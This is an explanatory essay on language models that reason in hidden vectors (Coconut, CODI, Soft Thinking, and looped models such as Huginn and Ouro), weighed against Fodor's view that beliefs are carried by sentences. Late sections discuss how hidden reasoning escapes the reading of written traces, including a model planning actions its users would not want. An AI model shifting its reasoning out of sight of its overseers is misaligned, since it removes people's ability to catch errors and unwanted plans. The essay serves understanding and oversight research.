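# Reasoning in hidden vectors and the sentential account of language model belief

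## What it means for a sentence to carry a belief

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model carries forward in vectors of numbers instead of writing it out as text. Most reasoning models do write out their reasoning between the question and the answer, in a text called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, which reads much like a person working on paper. It is natural to take the sentences of that trace as the model's beliefs along the way, and one account of model belief holds that these sentences are what carry the model's beliefs while it works on a problem. The account descends from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that humans think in sentences of an inner mental language. Fodor was writing about the mind, so applying his theory to a model's trace is a reconstruction.

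A model that reasons in hidden vectors poses a problem for the sentential account, because it can get from question to answer with no sentences in between. How serious the problem is depends partly on how the models work and partly on what a belief is.

### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. During training, it learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability.

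To make the prediction, the model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, which does not yet reflect the surrounding text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, drawing more from the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it". The vector that the model computes for one position in the text at one layer is called a hidden state. A text of a hundred tokens has a hundred hidden states at every layer, and the model predicts the next token from the last one in the top layer.

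Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, put the whole procedure in two equations. In slightly simplified notation:

H = Transformer(E)

p = softmax(Wh)

E is the sequence of embeddings for the text so far, H is the matrix of top-layer hidden states, and h is the last row of that matrix. Multiplying h by the weights W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) defines a deterministic version of the next step, which always takes the highest-scoring token, and a stochastic version, which samples a token according to the probabilities. The system adds the chosen token to the end of the text, embeds it, and repeats the process. Producing a reasoning trace takes a few dozen to a few thousand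 repetitions.

When an ordinary transformer picks a token, it loses some of the information in its hidden state, which might have encoded several plausible next steps or uncertainty about which was right. Only the token passes from the top layer back to the bottom, and the top-layer vector is not used again. Attention still lets later positions draw on the lower-layer hidden states of earlier ones, so *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chess, slightly overstates the loss when it describes all of this information as discarded at decoding.

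Latent reasoning designs change this loop. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues developed at Meta, skips picking a token and feeds h back in as the next input. Recurrent-depth models run the same layers several times before they produce each token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) treats these as two distinct families.

### Content and vehicle

Suppose a river lies north of a mountain. An English speaker can write "The river is north of the mountain". A French speaker can write "La rivière est au nord de la montagne". Someone who shares no language with either can draw a map, with north at the top and a blue line above a triangle. All three represent the river as north of the mountain, so on that point they are either all accurate or all inaccurate.

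They have the same content but different vehicles. A vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, gives the example of an adding machine. Physical states of the machine serve as numerals, which stand for numbers. When someone puts the machine into the states that stand for 2 and 3, it moves into the state that stands for 5. The numbers are contents and don't cause anything. Egan points out that a representation has its effects in virtue of its vehicle.

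A content is propositional if it can be true or false. The content *that the train is late* is propositional, but *train* and *late* on their own are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes a proposition as an abstract entity that determines a truth-condition, and reports little agreement beyond that. Some philosophers take propositions to be structures composed of concepts, and others take them to be sets of possible worlds. The true-or-false test is mostly enough for the question of what hidden vectors carry.

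Concepts can be active in a system without the system representing any particular proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, which leaves open whether it represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Representing a proposition is also not enough for belief, because people can hope, fear or suppose that it is true. To believe a proposition is to take it as true. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that the subtotal is 30 has the same proposition in mind as someone who believes it, but will use it differently.

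Being sentential, by contrast, is a property of a vehicle. A sentence has parts that appear with the same meaning in other sentences, and the arrangement of those parts helps to determine what the whole means. "The mountain is north of the river" has the same words as the earlier example but means the reverse. Some strings of adjacent words are not parts in this sense. In "John ran and Mary jumped", "John ran" is a meaningful part but "ran and Mary" is not.

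A mental state can have propositional content without having parts that match the parts of that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes an organism with two separate detectors. One goes into state alpha when P is true, and the other goes into state beta when P and Q are both true. The content of beta is a conjunction that includes P, yet beta does not contain alpha or resemble it. Fodor's view that such mental states typically do have matching parts is a substantive claim about how minds work, and he argued for it as one.

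Maps have reusable parts too. If the triangle is moved above the blue line, the map represents the mountain as north of the river. So a vehicle is sentential only if its reusable parts combine roughly as words do. Logic is the usual way to tell maps and sentences apart. Sentences have "not", "or" and "if", whereas the negation of a map is not a map. "There are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves the number and shape of the lakes open, which a map cannot easily do. Revision also affects the two differently. Moving the mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, but changing "15 km" to "20 km" in a sentence leaves every other sentence as it was. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between maps and sentences matters much, and a vector of several hundred numbers may not resemble either.

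If a model believes a proposition, it does not follow that the model contains a sentence expressing it. Nor does it follow that a vector cannot carry anything true or false because it is not built like a sentence. Chalmers rejects both inferences. He counts a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings as true or false, classes it among what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, and holds that a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought. A defender of Fodor can contest that, but needs an argument, because the definitions alone do not settle it.

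A vehicle of any kind must also do more than correlate with what it represents. On Millière and Buckner's account, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information in later processing, and the state can misrepresent the thing. A hidden state that happened to correlate with a subtotal, but that no later step used, would fail the second requirement.

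### Standing and active belief

A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call this a standing or dispositional belief. An occurrent belief is one that is active at the time, as when the same person answers a quiz question about France's capital. Chalmers maps this distinction onto neural networks, where standing attitudes would lie in the weights and active ones in the activations, which in a language model are the hidden states.

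The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary use they stay the same while the model works on a problem, whereas the hidden states are computed anew for each text. If a model has a standing belief about the capital of France, it has that belief before anyone asks. It cannot have a standing belief about the subtotal in a word problem it has never seen. It may well have something stored about 10 times 3, but the fact that these particular minutes come to 30 can appear only during the computation. Latent reasoning changes that computation, so it bears mainly on active belief.

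A third category is tacit belief. Most people believe in some sense that there are no elephants on Jupiter, though they have never thought about it. Fodor required an inner sentence only for beliefs that play a causal role in a process of thinking, so he did not require one for a tacit belief like this one. A subtotal that a later step adds to something else clearly plays such a role, so it is not a tacit belief.

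A written trace is neither weights nor activations. It is text that the model produces and then takes back as input, from which it computes new hidden states. Chalmers calls such text "pre-interpreted" because it is usually already in propositional form, in a natural language. He also warns that traces often misrepresent what happened inside the model and omit much of it. So even for a model that writes everything down, someone who says that the sentence carries the belief should specify whether they mean the written tokens or the hidden states that the model computes from them.

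### The subtotal of 30

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) includes a simple arithmetic problem. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. Over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long did she spend on them?

The reference solution has three written steps: 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. When a model writes these out, the subtotal 30 is easy to locate, since it appears in the first equation and again in the third. The first equation is a decent example of a sentential vehicle because its numerals and signs recur elsewhere with the same meaning, their order matters, and the whole is true or false. But the equation doesn't include minutes or crosswords, so those parts of the belief that Carmen spent 30 minutes on crosswords have to come from the question.

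Dilgren and Wiegreffe also gave the problem to a version of the language model GPT-2 Small that they had trained with the Coconut method. This model passes six hidden vectors back into itself, without writing any equations, and then correctly answers 70. To see what the vectors might hold, the researchers multiplied each top-layer hidden state by the model's output weights, as if to decode it, and listed the highest-scoring tokens. For the first hidden state, these include 3 and 10, ranked below a formatting symbol. For the next, 30 ranks first. Two positions later, 5 and 8 appear, then 40 ranks first, and 70 appears at the end of the hidden run.

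This looks much like the written solution, though it is a single example, and one the model got right. But the second hidden state yields only a ranking of tokens, with 30 at the top and −20 and 20 just below. A numeral is neither true nor false, and the list doesn't show whether the vector represents *the subtotal is 30* or only something to do with the number 30.

If the written step carried the belief that the subtotal is 30, accounts of belief differ on what, if anything, carries it in the hidden run. On a strict sentential account, nothing does unless the vectors themselves have a sentence-like structure. Someone who thinks that beliefs need inner representations, but not sentences, can say that the vector carries it, much as a map can carry a fact about a river. Dispositionalists and interpretationists, whom the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science groups together as superficialists,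 would say that the model believes the subtotal is 30 if its pattern of actual and potential behavior is that of a believer, whatever is inside it. Eliminativists, who hold that there are no beliefs, would say that neither run contained one. The hidden run may also have no subtotal in it to believe, because the model reached 70 by some other route. Or a hidden vector may have carried the belief in both runs, and the written equation was only a report of it.

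## How models reason in hidden vectors

The model that answered 70 to Carmen's problem without writing an equation was trained with a method called Coconut. It started as an ordinary language model and learned from written equations, which its training removed a step at a time. Coconut is a good place to begin because it changes little in the ordinary loop, and because several later designs try to fix its weaknesses.

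### Coconut

Coconut gives a model two modes. In language mode the model writes tokens as usual. In latent mode it feeds its latest top-layer hidden state back in as the next input. Hao and colleagues call a hidden state used in this way a continuous thought. One special token marks the beginning of latent mode and another marks the end. If the beginning marker is at position i, the model's inputs are

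e(x₁), e(x₂), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂, …

where e(x) is the embedding of token x and hᵢ is the top-layer hidden state at position i. So the first continuous thought is whatever the model has computed at the top layer once it has read the question and the marker. It enters at the bottom layer, passes up through the whole stack, and comes out as the second thought. The swap is possible because a hidden state contains as many numbers as an embedding, and a final normalization step keeps those numbers from getting too large.

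After the end marker, the inputs are token embeddings again. The thoughts stay in the sequence, though, and the model can attend to them as it would to written steps.

Hao and colleagues put the beginning marker straight after the question, so the starting point is fixed. To decide when to stop, they tried a small trained classifier applied to the thoughts, and also a fixed number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so they kept the fixed number. A model set to use six thoughts therefore uses six whether the problem has two steps or five.

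An ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Training starts with problems that have full written solutions. At stage k, the researchers replace the first k written steps with k × c continuous thoughts, where c is the number of thoughts per replaced step. For arithmetic, they set c to 2.

Carmen's problem has three written steps. At stage 1 the model would get the question, produce two thoughts, and then predict "5 × 8 = 40", "30 + 40 = 70" and the answer. At stage 2 it would produce four thoughts and then predict "30 + 40 = 70" and the answer. At stage 3 it would produce six thoughts and predict only the answer. Some arithmetic problems have more than three steps, so a last stage keeps the six thoughts and deletes any remaining written steps.

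The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, covers only the text that remains:

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | everything before xₜ)

The sum covers the tokens of the remaining steps and the answer but not the question or the thoughts, so no term compares a thought with the written step it replaced. Hao and colleagues stress that the objective encourages a thought to help predict later text, not to compress the deleted step.

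In Carmen's case the two are close, because the third equation uses the 30 from the deleted first one. A continuous thought that makes 30 available to later positions, in any form, will lower the loss, and so will one that provides another route to "30 + 40 = 70". Training doesn't require a continuous thought to translate the sentence it replaced, so it may not be a translation. Hao and colleagues see this as a chance for the model to find better representations of reasoning steps than language offers. The written solutions still matter a great deal to the method, because a model trained without the stages did no better than one that answered directly.

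### Coconut's results

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on three sets of problems. GSM8k contains grade-school word problems much like Carmen's. ProntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles in which the model has to work out what follows from stated rules. In ProsQA, the rules link made-up categories such as "lempus" and "grimpus", and the model has to find a chain of links that leads to the answer among many distracting branches. The figures below are from the August 2026 revision of the paper, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

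| Test | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 16.5% (2.2) | 42.9% (25.0) | 34.1% (8.2) |
| ProntoQA | 93.8% (3.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 99.8% (9.0) |
| ProsQA | 76.7% (8.2) | 77.5% (49.4) | 97.0% (14.2) |

The Coconut counts seem to include the six continuous thoughts, since taking away six leaves the length of a direct answer in every row.

On arithmetic, Coconut is twice as accurate as answering directly. It uses a third of the tokens of written reasoning but is almost nine points less accurate. ProntoQA is a poor test for comparing the methods, because a model that answers directly already gets 94% of it right. Coconut looks best on ProsQA, where written reasoning looks oddly weak and barely beats answering directly. The models that wrote out their reasoning often invented links between categories or followed a valid chain of links to the wrong category.

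Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result by saying that a continuous thought can keep several branches open, while a written step follows only one. They may be right, but versions of the model with the same staged training but no continuous thoughts score within two points of Coconut on ProsQA, so the score alone does not support the explanation. The GSM8k gap is harder to dismiss and was the obvious problem for the next group to work on.

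### CODI and Soft Thinking

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to training in stages. If a model fails to learn a good thought at one stage, or forgets it later, the error carries into the stages that follow. They instead use a single training stage, with one model in two roles.

As the teacher, the model gets the question with its written solution and learns to predict the text in the ordinary way. As the student, it gets only the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. Both parts lead up to the words "The answer is:". When the teacher reaches that colon, its hidden states reflect the written steps, because attention has drawn on them. The student's hidden states at the colon should ideally be the same, so training pushes them toward the teacher's at every layer:

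L_KD = (1/M) Σ |h_teacher − h_student|

The sum runs over the model's M layers. The teacher's hidden states are a fixed target in this term, so only the student's hidden states are adjusted to reduce the distance. The full loss adds this term to the ordinary prediction losses for the two parts.

Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's solution. In Carmen's problem, the solution would include "10 × 3 = 30" and "5 × 8 = 40" but not "30 + 40 = 70". If the last step were included, the teacher could copy 70 from it, and the hidden states at the colon would hold little of the reasoning.

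CODI therefore supervises one position, after the six thoughts. The student can use the thoughts in any way that works, and training doesn't assign the 30 to one thought and the 40 to another. A small trained network also transforms each hidden state before it goes back in as input.

With GPT-2, CODI gets 43.7% on GSM8k, against 44.1% for written reasoning, and answers about 2.7 times as fast. With LLaMA 3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion weights, it gets 55.6% against 61.6%. So the method roughly closes Coconut's gap in the smaller model but trails written reasoning by six points in the larger one. Two models are too few to show a trend, but the result is not encouraging for using the method in a model a hundred times larger.

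The way models embed and score tokens may explain trouble at larger sizes. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that models with fewer than about 7 billion weights typically use the same weights to embed tokens at the bottom and to score them at the top, so hidden states and embeddings lie in roughly the same space. Larger models usually have separate weights, so a top-layer hidden state is unlike anything the bottom layer has received, and the paper reports that this difference is hard to bridge even with extensive retraining. CODI's small network might bridge it, but Shen and colleagues' main results don't settle whether it does, because both of their models have well under 7 billion weights.

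Soft Thinking avoids the problem by sticking to embeddings. At each reasoning step, instead of choosing one token, the method averages the embeddings of all of them, weighted by probability:

next input = Σ p(k) e(k)

If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.7 and "40" a probability of 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "30" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "40". If it gives one token a probability of 1, the next input is that token's ordinary embedding. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) calls the probability distribution a soft token and the weighted average a soft input. When the most probable token is the marker for the end of thinking, the model goes back to picking tokens and writes its answer.

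This average passes on more information than a single token would, but less than Coconut does. It loses anything in the hidden state that doesn't affect the next-token probabilities. It also leaves out the least likely tokens, because in practice Zhang and colleagues filter them out before averaging.

The argument for Soft Thinking starts from the many traces that a model could write. The probability of an answer is its probability given each trace, weighted by how likely the model is to write that trace and summed over all traces. There are far too many traces to compute this sum, so Soft Thinking replaces it with one run on averaged inputs. The two would be equal if the model were linear. Neural networks are not linear, so the method makes an approximation at every step.

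The method requires no training, so it is easy to try on large models, but the model has not encountered such averages before. Long runs can degenerate into repetition, so Zhang and colleagues end the reasoning once the model has been confident about its next token for several steps in a row.

They tested the method on existing models with 32 and 70 billion weights. For the 32-billion model QwQ, average accuracy over three mathematics tests and one science test rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, and the average length fell from 6,472 tokens to 5,719. The gains are modest, but these models could already reason well in writing, unlike those used for Coconut and CODI.

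### Running the same layers again

Coconut, CODI and Soft Thinking do extra computation by adding positions to the sequence, while recurrent-depth models do it within a position, before generating the next token.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model of this kind called Huginn. It has 3.5 billion weights, and the researchers trained it on about 800 billion tokens. They divide its layers into an opening block P, a core block R and a closing block C:

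e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

P turns the text so far into vectors e. R takes e and the current state s and produces a new state, repeating this r times from a random starting state. C turns the last state into next-token probabilities. R receives e again on every loop, so the state can't drift away from the question. The random start encourages the model to settle on the same result wherever it begins.

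Huginn has eight layers, two in P, four in R and two in C. With 32 loops through R, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the researchers drew the number of loops at random, with an average of about 32, so that the model could later run with more or fewer.

Getting the model to use its loops took three attempts. In the first, the hidden states of different tokens became nearly identical, and learning stalled. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state s, so it predicted text equally well with 1 loop or 32. The second failure shows that an architecture can allow latent reasoning without the model doing any.

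The final version of Huginn clearly does better with more loops. Given eight worked examples, it solves none of the GSM8k problems with 1 loop and 42% with 32, under the more lenient scoring method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, it gets 23% with 4 loops, 32.5% with 8, 34% with 16 and 38% with 32. How soon the gains level off depends on the task. Without worked examples, the ARC score stops rising at around 8 to 12 loops, but with 25 or more examples it keeps rising until about 32 loops.

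Huginn's score of zero with one loop shows that it depends on its loops, but not that a model trained without loops would have failed. Geiping and colleagues therefore trained a twin that ran the core block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the twin solved 2% of the GSM8k problems and Huginn solved 10%. But the twin did far less computation per token, so this doesn't establish whether looping is better than adding more layers.

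Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a fairer comparison in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They trained models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing intermediate steps. On the hardest version, a model with 12 different layers got 35% right, while a model that ran 3 layers 4 times, using the same amount of computation, got 92%. Looping did not help models memorize facts; they stored about 2 bits per weight with or without it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping makes a model better at combining what it knows. This fits the results well, though both experiments used small models and artificial data.

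Their main models, Ouro, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, and the researchers trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro loops its entire stack of layers, not just a middle block. The first phase of training used 8 loops, but learning became unstable, so the researchers cut the number to 4.

Ouro can also stop early. After each loop, a small gate estimates the probability of stopping there, and the model stops once the accumulated probability passes a threshold the user sets. Ordinary training would make the gate always pick the last loop, so Zhu and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards spreading the probability across loops. With the best version of the gate, Ouro scores 66% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% using all four.

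The smaller Ouro model beats Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many weights, on GSM8k by 79% to 73%, but loses to it on MMLU by 67% to 73%. The larger Ouro model is about level with 8-billion-parameter models overall and well ahead on some mathematics. Much of this advantage is a saving in memory rather than computation, since running a 2.6-billion-parameter model four times takes about as much arithmetic per token as running a 10-billion-parameter model once.

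Adding loops helps only up to a point. The table below shows Ouro's scores with different numbers of loops, including more than the four used in training. The second column is for a version trained further on worked solutions. OlympiadBench is a set of competition problems in science and mathematics.

| Loops | 1.4B base model, MMLU | 2.6B reasoning model, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 19.0% |
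| 2 | 60.4% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 39.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the second loop. The fourth adds about a point, and by the eighth the reasoning model has lost almost half its score. The computation seems to improve up to a fixed number of passes and then get worse. If each loop were a further step of thinking, one might instead expect a model with more loops to solve harder problems.

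Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, found an even sharper limit in a programming model with 7 billion weights, trained on 18 trillion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, the model scored 43.0% with 1 loop, 64.4% with 2 and 27.6% with 3. Each version was trained and tested with the same number of loops, so unfamiliarity with the third loop can't explain the drop.

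Their explanation is specific to their design. To save time, LoopCoder-v2 runs the loops for neighboring tokens in parallel, so each token starts its second loop from the state of the token before it instead of its own. This mismatch does about the same harm on every loop, while the benefit of looping shrinks, so from the third loop onward the harm exceeds the benefit. Ordinary looping doesn't have this mismatch. But Yang and colleagues also found that the later loops made smaller changes, which tended to go back and forth, and Huginn and Ouro also show diminishing returns of some kind.

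### What is left of the written trace

Huginn, Ouro and LoopCoder-v2 all write tokens, as ordinary models do, and they can also write out their reasoning. Looping moves some of the work out of this written reasoning but does not replace it. Huginn scores 42% on GSM8k when given worked examples that set out the steps, and Ouro's scores on competition problems come from a version that writes at length before it answers.

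Looped models such as Ouro are a less clear-cut test of the sentential account of belief than Coconut, which has no written reasoning steps left by its last stage of training. Ouro still writes sentences that a defender of the account can point to, but it does about four times as much computation between one word and the next as an ordinary model with the same layers. It might work out a subtotal in those loops without writing it down.

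*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model that passes the final hidden state at each token, along with the token itself, into the computation for the next token. The model still writes text, but the text is no longer the only information passed from its last layer back to its first.

| Design | What the model carries into its next step | What happens to the written trace |
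|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The embedding of one token | It stays in full. |
| Coconut | The top-layer hidden state | It disappears, or begins partway through if latent mode ends early. |
| CODI | The hidden state, after a small trained network | It disappears. |
| Soft Thinking | An average of token embeddings | It becomes a series of mixtures, each with a most probable token that a person can read off. |
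| Huginn and Ouro | A hidden state from loop to loop, and one token from position to position | It stays, with more computation between its tokens. |
| LoopCoder-v2 | The same, but each later loop starts from the previous token's state | It stays, with more computation between its tokens. |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer | One token together with the last hidden state | It stays, alongside a hidden channel. |

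### Latent reasoning in late 2026

As of October 2026, no deployed frontier model is publicly known to reason in hidden vectors. This is only weak evidence that none does, because developers disclose little about their architectures and a looped model's output looks like any other model's. The published systems are research models. LoopCoder-v2, with 7 billion weights, is the largest model described here that was built for latent reasoning from the start. Soft Thinking has run on a model ten times that size, but it only changes how a model trained to write is decoded.

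Designs that remove the written trace have matched written reasoning only in very small models or on narrow tests. CODI matches it on grade-school arithmetic with GPT-2, and Coconut does better than it on logic puzzles with made-up words. Looped models have much stronger results on harder problems, but they also use written reasoning to get them. The evidence so far is that hidden computation is a useful addition to a trace, but we don't know whether it could replace one in a large general-purpose model.

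The usual argument for having models reason in hidden vectors starts from the information that a token leaves out. Ouro chooses from 49,152 tokens, so each choice passes on at most about 16 bits, while the hidden state behind it contains 2,048 numbers. An ordinary model can still recover some of the lost information by attending to earlier positions. Experiments with the Recurrent Looped Transformer suggest that the rest can matter, at least for tasks that require keeping track of something. One task was to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. After training on strings of up to 40 bits, two versions of the model were right every time on 256-bit strings, while an ordinary transformer did no better than chance. But these models have fewer than 30 million weights, and writing out a running total in tokens would also have carried the information forward.

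Hao and colleagues raise another objection to written reasoning, that it allocates computation poorly. Most tokens in a trace just make the text fluent and a few require real planning, yet the model does nearly the same amount of computation for each. A looped model can in principle do more computation for the hard ones. Geiping and colleagues add that looping needs less memory than a very long trace and doesn't require specially written demonstrations. They also hope that it will capture kinds of thinking that people find hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning.

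The main practical objection is that training is slow. When a model learns from a written trace, it can process all the positions at once because the whole text already exists. It has to compute continuous thoughts one at a time, because each depends on the one before. With n thoughts, Coconut needs n + 1 sequential passes through the model for every training example. The Recurrent Looped Transformer has the same difficulty at every token. In one timing test, training steps ran more than four times as fast with the feedback switched off.

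Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, has also been difficult. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro without success. The standard software for quickly generating many answers requires every token to take the same amount of computation, but Ouro's early stopping makes the amount vary. When they fixed the number of loops at four, training went smoothly but the model didn't improve. They suspect that it was too small to gain much more, so the result may not tell us much about looping in general. Still, a developer with a working method for written reasoning would be giving it up for something unproven.

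The other objection to reasoning in hidden vectors is that people cannot read them as they can a written trace. If a model gets Carmen's problem wrong, its trace may show that it multiplied 10 by 8. If a model is planning an action that its users would not want, the plan may appear in the trace before the model acts. To find such errors or plans in hidden vectors, people need a tool for interpreting the vectors, and the tool may be wrong.

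Zhu and colleagues reverse this argument. They say that written traces are often rationalizations of an answer the model has already reached, and that Ouro's hidden states are a more faithful record because the model computes its answer through them. To support this, they gave models pairs of questions from the website Quora and asked whether the two meant the same thing. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary reasoning model, a simple classifier could predict the eventual answer almost perfectly from the model's internal state before the model had written any reasoning. Ouro's answer after the second loop, by contrast, matched its answer after the fourth for only 36% of the pairs.

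This shows that Ouro's later loops affect its answers, and that Qwen's trace probably did little on this task. It does not show that anyone can tell what Ouro is doing, since a process can cause an answer and still be unreadable. Agreement of 36% is also strangely low for a yes-or-no question, since two coin flips would agree half the time, so the answers after the second loop may lean toward one side. The same paper proposes screening the model's output for safety by looking at what it would say after an early loop, on the grounds that early and final predictions are closely aligned, but they were not closely aligned on the Quora questions.

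A better reply to the charge that traces are unfaithful is that models need the trace to solve some problems. These problems take more steps in a row than a model's layers can perform in one pass, so an ordinary model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The trace must therefore contain the results that later steps need, though possibly in a misleading form. This makes the trace informative on such problems, even though Chalmers and others are right that a trace can misrepresent what happened inside the model.

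Each added loop makes a model less dependent on writing down intermediate results. A model that can run the equivalent of 132 layers before it produces a token can work through more of a problem between tokens. A developer could add loops for efficiency and see no obvious sign that the model was doing less of its reasoning in the written trace, because the trace could read as well as before.

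## The view that the sentences of a trace carry the belief

The model's written solution to Carmen's problem includes "10 × 3 = 30", and two lines later the model adds that 30 to 40. The equation seems to do what a belief about the subtotal would do. The best argument that the equation carries this belief begins with Fodor's theory of what a belief is and why a thinker needs something like sentences to have one.

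### The belief box

Fodor analyzes belief as a relation between a thinker and a mental representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his analysis this way:

X believes that p if and only if X believes* at least one mental representation, S, whose meaning is that p.

The starred verb stands for a functional role. To believe* S is, roughly, to use S as true, by drawing conclusions from it and acting on it in light of one's desires. Philosophers call this role the "belief box", though it is not a place in the head. Someone who believes that there is orange juice in the fridge has a representation with that meaning in the belief box, while someone who wants this to be true has the same representation in the desire box.

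The account so far allows S to be a map. Fodor adds that S is structured like a sentence, and that thinking is a causal sequence of such representations. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", meaning that a belief can affect a train of thought only if a representation with that content is present.

The slogan does not apply to the rules that take a thinker from one representation to the next. Daniel Dennett objected to Fodor by describing a chess program that, according to a rival programmer, "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program expresses that advice. A defender of Fodor can reply that the program represents positions on the board but never consults a rule about the queen, so the theory doesn't require it to represent one. Similarly, a model that writes "10 × 3 = 30" need not also write the rule "multiply the time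 per puzzle by the number of puzzles".

### Why sentences?

One argument for sentence-like representations is that a person could have an unlimited number of different thoughts. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on. Fodor explains this productivity with a finite stock of mental words and some rules for combining them. A skeptic can reply that nobody has infinitely many thoughts, so the unlimited capacity may be an idealization that needs no explanation.

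The argument from systematicity avoids that reply. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. One would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same three parts in different arrangements. If each thought were a separate, unstructured state, it would be strange for the two abilities always to occur together.

Inference shows a similar pattern. Someone who can infer that it is raining from "it is raining and it is cold" can do the same with any other pair of claims. On Fodor's account, a single mechanical operation detaches one half of a conjunction, whatever the halves are about. He thought this also explained how a physical device could be rational. A machine can respond to the shapes of symbols without access to their meanings, and if its rules are well chosen, it will still go from true premises to true conclusions. Some philosophers object that meaning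 must also play a causal role, but they can agree with Fodor that the symbols have parts.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used these arguments against neural networks in 1988. As Millière and Buckner describe the dilemma, either a network fails to be productive and systematic or it succeeds by implementing an ordinary system of symbols. A reasoning trace offers a way out of this dilemma, because a network that writes down its steps has structured symbols to work with even if there are none inside it.

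This is only a partial answer, because English is systematic whatever the model is like. English contains both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but that doesn't guarantee that a model that can reason from one can reason from the other. Fodor's arguments are about what a thinker can do, so anyone who defends this view has to show that the model uses the structure of the sentences it writes.

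### Natural language as a medium of thought

Fodor's inner sentences are in Mentalese, a mental language that he took to be innate and common to the whole species. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich mentions a rival proposal by Gilbert Harman, on which a Korean speaker's beliefs are relations to sentences of Korean. Harman's sentences are closer to a trace in English, although they are still inside the head.

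Carruthers (1996) argued that people do much of their conscious thinking in natural language sentences, whereas many cognitive scientists think that language is only a channel for getting thoughts in and out. In *The cognitive functions of language*, he later made the more specific proposal that the mind has specialized systems for things such as geometry, physical objects and other people's minds, and that sentences combine what these systems produce. On this view, an inner sentence is sometimes an inseparable part of the event that carries the thought.

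The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson. They hid an object in a room, spun people around to disorient them, and asked them to find the object. To pick the right corner, people had to combine the shape of the room with the color of a wall. Adults could do this, but not while repeating speech they heard through headphones. Clapping back a rhythm, which taxed memory at least as much, did not interfere. Among children, only those who spontaneously combined spatial and color words in their speech succeeded.

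Carruthers does not think all thought is like this. He describes a man with severe aphasia who could neither produce nor understand sentences, yet still drove, looked after the family finances and passed tests of reasoning about other people's false beliefs. Carruthers also limits his claim about sentences to how human minds happen to work, and allows that another kind of mind could combine information using something other than natural language. So his theory gives no reason to expect that a language model has to write sentences to think, or that the sentences it writes are beliefs.

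Clark (2006), in *Material Symbols*, explains the same experiment differently. He says words help people direct their attention to a combination of features, much as a spade helps them dig. In his view, a word can be part of a hybrid vehicle of thought, along with non-linguistic representations in the brain. He rejects both the idea that people think in English and the idea that words work only by being translated into an inner code.

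His main example is the thought that there are 98 toys on a table. Few people can picture 98 things as distinct from 97. Clark suggests that people think of the exact number by combining the numeral with a rough sense of where it falls on a number line. In support, he cites a study by Dehaene and colleagues in which Russian-English bilinguals practiced sums in one language. When tested in the other language, the bilinguals were slower at exact sums but not at approximate ones.

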